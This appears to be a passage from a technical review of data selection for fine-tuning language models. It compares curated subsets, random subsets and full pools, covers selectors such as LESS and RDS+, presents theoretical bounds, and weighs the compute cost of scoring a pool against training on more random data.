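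But the rise from 28.4 to 64.6 wasn't steady. Accuracy on hard problems was flat between 10,000 and 114,000 examples, and the last increase coincided with a change of source. There are only 12 problems, so each counts for 8.3 points. Four other problems remained almost completely unsolved at every size.

Sun and colleagues also tried selecting examples by similarity, using the test problems themselves as the trusted set. For each hard problem, they used embeddings to find the 90 most similar questions in the pool. Training on the resulting set of about 1,000 gave a score of 33.6 on the hard problems, 5 points better than a random set but worse than 2,000 random examples. In a similar test over medium and hard problems, the most similar examples gave an overall score of 56.0, random ones 55.7 and the least similar 49.6. Avoiding irrelevant examples helped, but among relevant ones the closest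 matches were no better than a random sample.

Dohmatob and colleagues explain the conflict between these studies by treating the base model as the generator in their theory. They call it strong on most AIME problems, where a few hard examples should suffice, and weak on the hardest, where it should need more data. This fits the experiments poorly, because the base model solved only about 15% of the problems before fine-tuning, and Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the training solutions. Sun and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a model can learn a style of reasoning from a small set but needs more practice to execute it reliably.

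*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 34.0 after training on the LIMO data, 36.9 on the s1 data and 37.1 on 1,000 random examples from the paper's own pool. With 500,000 random examples, it reached 48.3. The test favors the paper's data, because its pool covers many sciences while LIMO is purely mathematical. But this doesn't explain the steady gain from adding random examples, since they all came from the same pool. Choosing difficult examples with varied reasoning strategies also helped, but less as the dataset grew.

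### Small sets and repetition

A small set can also beat a larger one because the model sees each example more often. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated this effect from curation by drawing nested random subsets from one pool of reasoning examples. They kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied only how many distinct examples those updates used. Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2 on three tests after one pass over 51,200 examples, 38.5 after 16 passes over 3,200, and 38.4 after 128 passes over 400.

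So training on a random subset can more than double the score from training on a set 128 times its size. A major reason is that the model learns to finish its answers when it makes more passes over the data. It completed only 24% of them within the length limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. When a study gives a small curated set and a large corpus the same number of updates, the small set may win only because the model makes more passes over it. The *s1* comparison seems to avoid this problem, because GPU time grew almost in proportion to the number of examples, which suggests a similar number of passes over each set.

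With the number of passes fixed at 16, how much extra data helped depended on which model wrote the solutions. Increasing the data from 400 to 1,600 examples raised the average from 26.1 to 35.5 when the solutions came from a model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 20.6 to 20.8 when they came from one with 0.6 billion. This agrees with the theory, in which more data from a poor generator soon stops helping.

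Wrong final answers, however, did surprisingly little harm. After 16 passes over solutions that reached the wrong answer, the model scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 29.3 on GPQA, compared with 37.3 and 23.4 for solutions that reached the right one. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the failed solutions came from harder problems and still showed useful reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues also kept incorrect solutions, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the selected 1,000 correct. A filter that checks final answers may therefore remove useful examples, at least when the goal is to teach long reasoning rather than facts.

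Selecting for low loss on held-out trusted answers could also reject the data or the amount of training that produces the best model. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, the loss on held-out examples kept rising while test scores improved. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same pattern with LIMA, and they chose when to stop training by reading its answers.

### Subsets compared with their own pool

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how easily a difference in source can look like a benefit of curation. Smaller versions of its corpus had seemed better than larger ones. In a controlled test on a single pool, training on all 62,562 reasoning examples gave a score of 69.5, the best-structured quarter gave the same score, and a random quarter gave 69.0. The preregistered prediction was that selection would win by more than 2 points.

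*CHIMERA* (2026) reports that a compact synthetic dataset raised the scores of a strong 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, while OpenThoughts-114K and another dataset of about 100,000 examples lowered them. The datasets again come from different sources, so this is evidence for using better data rather than less data. But it shows that a large dataset can make a model worse if the model already reasons better than the examples.

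Training on a subset can work better than training on the full pool. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search over combinations of filters that improved average reasoning scores by 1.8 to 3.7 points over the full pool for three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. On graph problems not used in the search, the smallest model still did better with the full pool. In reinforcement learning, *LIMR* (2025) selected problems on which the model's rewards followed its overall learning curve. Training on these problems, a sixth of the pool, worked at least as well as training on all of it.

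The right level of difficulty also depends on the model. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compares training on solutions to which the model already assigns high probability with training on those to which it assigns low probability. High-probability solutions gave faster and steadier gains early on, especially for small models. Low-probability solutions became more useful for larger models with longer training, but small models trained on them often gave shallow or repetitive answers. This resembles the shift from easy to hard examples in the theory, except that here the shift depends on the model rather than the labels.

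The table below covers only studies that compared selected data with the pool it came from. The differences are in percentage points.

| Study | Pool | Main fault | Share kept | Difference from full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues (DVRL) | CIFAR-100 images | 40% wrong labels | Not fixed | +15.9 |
| Shi and colleagues (S-BDS) | Medical answers | 20% unsafe | 80% | +12.0 and +5.8 (safe rate) |
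| Chen and colleagues (LOOM) | Questions, mathematics and code | 40% mismatched responses | Half of each batch | +5.9 |
| Calian and colleagues | The Pile (pretraining) | Little earlier filtering | 25% | +4.7 |
| Calian and colleagues | C4 (pretraining) | Few, already filtered | 90% | +0.5 |
| Jha and colleagues | Four classification datasets | No added errors | 5% | −7.2 to +10.8 |
| Xia and colleagues (LESS) | General instructions | Mostly off-target | 5% | −1.7 to +3.0 |
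| *LIMR* | 8,523 mathematics problems | Some teach little | 16% | Equal or better |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 59,000 reasoning examples | Many too easy | 1.7% | −3.3 to +0.2 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 62,562 reasoning examples | Uneven structure | 25% | 0.0 |

Small curated sets beat the full corpus most clearly when many examples in the corpus taught something the test penalized, such as wrong labels, unsafe answers or responses to other questions, and the selector could recognize those faults. When many examples were merely easy or poorly structured, removing them saved computation but left accuracy about the same. Similarly, under LOOM's condition for individual batches, half a batch beats the whole only if some examples are much noisier than others.

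Enough useful data must also remain after filtering. Keeping 5% of the pool worked when the target was narrow, but not on ANLI, where all the clusters were about equally useful.

The selector accounts for only part of a gain over the full pool. Random selection also raised the safe rate on the medical pool, and in the search over filter combinations it achieved about half of the smallest model's gain.

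## Comparisons with random selection, and the cost of selecting

Fine-tuning on a random subset can itself beat fine-tuning on the full pool, so a selector should be compared with a random subset of the same size. Random selection also needs no computation. Several groups have made this comparison since 2024, but many of the selectors they tested had no trusted set, so their discouraging results may not apply to selectors that have one.

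### Tests from 2024

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed LESS) had six selectors each choose 10,000 examples from two large collections, OpenHermes 2.5 (about a million examples) and the English part of WildChat (440,000 conversations with ChatGPT). They fine-tuned two models on each selection and on five random draws. The table gives averages over six scores in reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

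| Training data | OpenHermes: Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes: Qwen2 7B | WildChat: Llama 3 8B | WildChat: Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
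| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

IFD selects examples in which the question does little to make the answer more predictable, and SelectIT has language models rate the examples. DiverseEvol selects examples far from those it has already selected, and ZIP selects examples that compress poorly together.

In 5 of the 24 comparisons, the selector scored higher than all five random draws. A selector no better than chance would do so one time in six, or about 4 times in 24. In 10 comparisons the selector scored lower than all five draws, which would also happen about 4 times by chance. The random draws are useful for judging results in other studies, since their scores varied by 2.4 points with Llama 3 on OpenHermes.

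Xia, Yu and colleagues also report that no selector was significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. This test adds little because it ranks scores from different benchmarks together, and scores differ by up to 50 points between benchmarks but usually by only a few between methods. Even a selector that narrowly beat all five random draws on every benchmark would get a p-value above 0.25.

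The larger limitation is that the experiment doesn't test selection with a trusted set. Only LESS normally uses one, and here its target was 1,000 random examples from the pool, so it selected examples typical of the pool, with no information about the tests. The experiment is still good evidence against several general measures of quality.

A simpler rule, choosing examples by length within clusters of similar text, did better for Llama 3. It gave averages of 56.2 and 55.5, above every random draw, though Qwen2 gained nothing. Ten thousand long examples contain more text than ten thousand random ones, so some of Llama 3's gain may come from training on more tokens. *TRIM* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the number of tokens. With 800,000 tokens of instructions, removing near-duplicates and selecting for diversity each gave a small model almost the same perplexity as random selection,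 which did slightly better than both. Neither filter used a trusted set.

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) varied more of the setup in *Chasing Random*, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four instruction collections and testing it on four sets of benchmarks. They used four selectors: IFD; a rule that keeps the longest responses; scoring by GPT-3.5; and DEITA, which combines a trained quality scorer with a check for similar examples. None of the four uses a trusted set either.

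The rankings changed with almost every experimental choice, including the number of examples selected and the test used. On Dolly, a collection of 15,000 human-written examples, IFD was the best method for selecting 5,000 examples and the worst for selecting 10,000. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on a broader group of tests that included MMLU. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection when GPT-4 compared the models' answers. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the better of two responses, training on the full collection worked best.

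The selectors still had some ability to tell useful examples from less useful ones. When Diddee and Ippolito trained models on random examples that no selector had chosen, the models usually did worse than those trained on any other subset. They conclude that selection should be more dependable when the developer knows the target task, as is the case with a trusted set.

### Large pools with known targets

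Ivison and colleagues tested both kinds of selector on the same pool of 5.8 million instructions, most of them from two sources. They first selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, either from the whole pool or from 200,000 of its examples. They then selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. The trusted sets had between 8 and 500 examples per task. Because the pool was unbalanced, they used a second random baseline that draws equally from each source. The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B.

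| Method | Uses a trusted set | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | No | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | No | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | No | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | No | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | Yes | 44.2 | – | – |
| NV-Embed embeddings | Yes | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
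| GTR embeddings | Yes | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | Yes | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Every selector without a trusted set scored below both plain and balanced random selection in all three settings. The selectors that used a trusted set all scored above plain random selection, and they beat balanced random selection in eight of ten cases. This difference explains much of why the results of 2024 were poor.

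RDS+, which compares averaged hidden states, did best throughout. Its lead over balanced random selection grew from 4.2 points with the smaller pool to 9.4 with the larger one, because a larger pool contains more close matches for any task. Selecting the examples with the highest loss worked less well with the larger pool, probably because a larger pool also contains more extreme outliers. Nearly two thirds of the 9.4-point lead came from two tasks, open-ended chat and grade-school mathematics. On MMLU the lead was 2.2 points. All the RDS+ scores come from single runs.

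Training on 326,000 examples selected with RDS+, about 6% of the pool, worked as well as training on the whole pool, and training on more than a million selected examples worked better. On a second pool of 4.8 million examples, with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ beat balanced random selection by only 1.4 points (76.1 to 74.7).

A mismatched trusted set also hurt results badly on that second pool. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the trusted examples with difficult chat requests from Arena Hard, the average fell to 67.3, more than 7 points below random selection. Chat improved, but multilingual question answering scored only 49.4, compared with 68.8 for balanced random data. On the first pool, selecting with the same trusted set had given a score of 50.4, almost as high as selecting with examples from the actual tasks.

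### Separating the representation from the rule

RDS+ beat LESS in these tests, but the two methods originally differed in both what they compared and how they picked examples. LESS compared gradients and used the doubly greedy rule, while RDS+ compared hidden states and used round-robin. Nayak and colleagues separated the representation, which turns each example into a vector, from the selection rule, which uses the similarities to choose a subset, and varied one while holding the other fixed.

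The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a pool of about 198,000 instructions, and five tasks with 8 to 81 trusted examples each. In the test that sorts the pool into ten bands by distance from the trusted set, LESS was the only representation whose distances consistently predicted loss on the trusted set. With LESS, the closest band produced the lowest loss on all five tasks, and the loss rose steadily with distance. This pattern also held for four other models and for a second pool.

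Test scores followed the loss less closely. With LESS, scores mostly fell as distance increased on four of the five tasks. But on four of the five tasks, the closest band by sentence embeddings led to a better test score than the closest band by LESS, even though the embedding band gave a much higher loss on the trusted set. Nayak and colleagues also divided the closest band into ten narrower ones. LESS still ranked these correctly by loss, but the test scores hardly differed. The loss measures how well the model predicts every word of the trusted answers, while most of the tests check only the final answer.

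They next compared the representations at budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, using round-robin selection and three runs each. LESS had the lowest trusted-set loss on every task. It also had the best test scores on BIG-Bench Hard, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), while RDS+ was best on grade-school mathematics. On coding, random selection did about as well as the other methods at larger budgets. When they used only LESS and varied the selection rule, round-robin tended to work best at small budgets and the optimal-transport rules at larger ones.

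The advantage over random selection generally shrank as the budget grew. Suppose 2,000 of the 198,000 examples are useful. With a budget of 500, a perfect selector picks 500 useful examples and a random draw picks about 5. With a budget of 10,000, the selector picks all 2,000 useful examples and 8,000 others, while the random draw picks about 100 useful ones. If a model can learn most of what the useful examples offer from the first hundred, the two resulting models will perform similarly.

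Models sometimes scored best without fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned Qwen3 4B Base scored higher than the models that Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned from it. The scoring method may partly explain this result. Zhang and colleagues found that under the original MMLU-Pro test, many fine-tuned models didn't give their answers in the expected format, so accuracy depended mainly on format. To compare LESSER with the other methods, they retrained the models and put five worked examples in each prompt.

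The results also depended on the pool. On Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, code and safety data, RDS+ and sentence embeddings often matched or beat LESS on three of the five tasks. LESS remained best on TyDiQA. No selection rule was reliably better than the others, and random selection was again competitive at larger budgets. Nayak and colleagues point out that this pool was already well curated, so a selector had less to remove.

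### Two bounds on the benefit of selection

Nayak and colleagues' first theorem, which helped explain why resemblance can fail, limits the test loss of a model trained on a subset $S$. In full, it is

$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \zeta\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{c'}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tilde\lambda,$$

where $W_1$ is the transport distance, $Q$ the trusted set, $T$ the test data, $c'$ a constant and $\tilde\lambda$ the error that remains even if one model is chosen to suit all three datasets. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$.

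The second term is the distance from the trusted set to the test data. No choice of $S$ can reduce it, so a perfect match to the wrong trusted set can still leave the bound high, as with Arena Hard. The factor $\zeta$ reflects the limited size of each dataset:

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{|Q|}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{|T|}}.$$

For grade-school mathematics, the three parts are 0.04 for the 500 selected examples, 0.71 for the 8 trusted ones and 0.03 for the 1,319 test questions. Most of the total of 0.78 comes from the trusted set being so small, so selecting 10,000 examples instead of 500 would lower it only to 0.74.

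These numbers show which quantities matter, but they aren't a guarantee for real data, because the proof requires a trusted set larger than a constant times $\delta^{-(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With only ten dimensions and $\delta = 0.1$, that is a trillion times the constant.

The second theorem limits how much selection can gain over a random subset of the same size. Let $S^*$ be the subset of size $B$ closest to the trusted set, $D$ the pool, and $\Delta$ the greatest distance between two points in the pool. Then, again with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

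$$L_T(\theta_{\text{random}}) - L_T(\theta_{S^*}) \le C\,\bigl[W_1(S^*, Q) + W_1(Q, D) + \rho(B)\bigr], \qquad \rho(B) = \Delta\left(\frac{c_d}{B^{1/d}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2B}}\right),$$

where $C$ and $c_d$ are constants. The proof first shows that training on two similar datasets gives models with similar test losses. It then measures the distance from the random subset to $S^*$ in three stages: from the random subset to the pool, from the pool to the trusted set, and from the trusted set to $S^*$. The term $\rho(B)$ covers the first stage. It shrinks as $B$ grows, because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely.

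Nayak and colleagues use this result to explain why the advantage of selection fades. On MMLU-Pro, the measured gap in loss between LESS and random selection shrank as the budget grew. But the theorem explains little of this with the 8,192 dimensions of LESS's vectors, where raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers $B^{-1/d}$ by only 0.04%. In three dimensions it would fall by 63%, so the explanation requires the data to vary in only a few directions, which is possible. The distance from the pool to the trusted set doesn't shrink as the budget grows, so selection could keep an advantage when the pool is mostly off-target. The proof also assumes a loss with a single minimum, unlike that of a language model. And the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gain from selection, which can fall without the actual gain falling.

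### What a score costs

The comparisons so far used selected and random subsets of the same size. But a developer who skips selection can use the saved computation to train on more random data.

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a model with $P$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2P$ FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about $4P$, half to carry the error back through the layers and half to compute the gradients of the parameters. Training therefore takes about $6P$ FLOPs per token.

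Computing a full gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, as a training step does. Doing this for the whole pool at four checkpoints takes $4 \times 6P = 24P$ FLOPs per pool token, as much as training on the pool for four epochs. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a pool of 100 million tokens, that is $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. Training on a selected 5% of the pool for two epochs takes $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, a fortieth as many.

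LESS reduces this by computing gradients only for its small LoRA matrices. Backpropagation still has to pass through the frozen layers, so this removes only the last $2P$. That leaves about $16P$ for four checkpoints, or 2.7 epochs, not counting the warm-up.

Let $s$ be the scoring cost per pool token, in multiples of $P$, and $b$ the share of the pool selected. Two epochs on the selection cost $12b$ on the same scale. With the same total computation, a developer could train for two epochs on a random subset that is larger by the factor

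$$r = 1 + \frac{s}{12b}.$$

Selection saves computation only if random selection would need more than $r$ times as many examples to do equally well. The table gives $r$ for a selection of 5%.

| How the pool is scored | FLOPs per pool token | Equivalent epochs on the pool | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, four checkpoints | $24P$ | 4 | 41 |
| LoRA gradients, four checkpoints | $16P$ | 2.7 | 28 |
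| LoRA gradients from a proxy a tenth the size | $1.6P$ | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| LoRA gradients from a proxy a fiftieth the size | $0.32P$ | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| LoRA gradients shared by 20 target tasks | $0.8P$ per task | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| One forward pass (RDS+, LESSER) | $2P$ | 0.33 | 4.3 |

The pool is only 20 times as large as the selection, so if $r$ is above 20, training for two epochs on the entire pool would take less computation than selecting. For a single task, gradients from the full-size model are then worth computing only if training on the data selected with them produces a better model than training on the whole pool.

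Small proxies seem to give the most benefit for their compute of the options in the table, provided the data they select suits the larger model. Nayak and colleagues selected data for Llama 2 7B with two SmolLM models of 135 million parameters, each about a fiftieth of its size. The selected data matched or beat random data on all five tasks, and sometimes beat data selected with Llama 2 7B itself. Pythia-160M, an older model of similar size, often did no better than random selection. It's not yet clear how to tell in advance which proxies will work.

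Forward-only scoring also takes a smaller share of the total computation as the selection grows. For 10,000 examples from Ivison and colleagues' pool of 5.8 million, $r$ is 98, so the same computation could train a model on nearly a million random examples. For 326,000 examples, $r$ is 4. This roughly agrees with their measurements, in which RDS+ began to outperform random selection for the same total computation at about 326,000 examples. (Their formula counts two forward passes over the pool, which would make $r$ about 7.) Scoring their second pool took 87 hours of GPU time, while training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour.

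Diddee and Ippolito used rental prices to compare the cost of selecting data with the cost of fine-tuning on all of it. Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 examples, cost $15.60. Selecting from it cost $12.66 with GPT-3.5, $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with IFD. For the largest collection, with 196,000 examples, full fine-tuning cost $216, while selection cost $130 with DEITA and $427 with IFD. Random selection and choosing the longest responses cost almost nothing.

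### Selection and training under one budget

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested the trade-off directly. They looked for the subset with the best performance under a single limit $K$ on computation,

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K.$$

The sum covers the whole pool, because a selector has to score the examples that it rejects as well as those it keeps.

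They trained more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of about 100 million tokens. They tested the models on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. They compared random selection with BM25 (a word-matching score), embeddings from a small model, perplexity, and LESS. A 7-billion-parameter model computed the perplexity and LESS scores, regardless of the size of the model being trained.

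When only training compute was counted, LESS performed best and perplexity came second. When selection compute was included, BM25 and embeddings gave better results than LESS for the same total compute with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. This is because LESS needed $8.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs to score the pool, while BM25 needed about $10^8$ and embeddings needed $4.4 \times 10^{16}$, the latter being around 1% of an epoch of training on the pool. BM25 and embeddings also use the trusted set, so this result supports targeted selection that uses little compute rather than random selection.

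Each training step of a 70-billion-parameter model takes ten times as much computation, but computing the scores takes no more than before. At this size, perplexity and LESS did better than the methods that need less computation once the selection exceeded 5% of the pool. Yin and Rush fitted curves to their results and estimate that selecting by perplexity becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the selecting model, and selecting by gradients when it is about 10 times as large. These ratios come from one family of models and one pool, and would change if the selector used smaller proxies or fewer checkpoints.

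Reusing LESS's stored gradients for several target tasks also spreads the computation for scoring across them. With a 7-billion-parameter selector, LESS matched the best methods for a given amount of computation when 10 tasks shared the scoring, and outperformed them when 20 did. A developer who fine-tunes one model for one purpose doesn't get this benefit. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend simple heuristics or random sampling when computation is limited, unless a smaller model can do the selecting. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) makes the computation budget part of the bilevel problem, since short and long training runs may need different data.

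Yin and Rush's fitted curves assume that every selection method eventually matches the performance of training on the whole pool, and that a good selector only gets there sooner. That is reasonable for the curated instruction collections they used. But if many of the pool's answers are wrong or unsafe, training on more random examples may never match training on a well-chosen subset. The developer then has to weigh the value of a better model against the computation saved by random selection.
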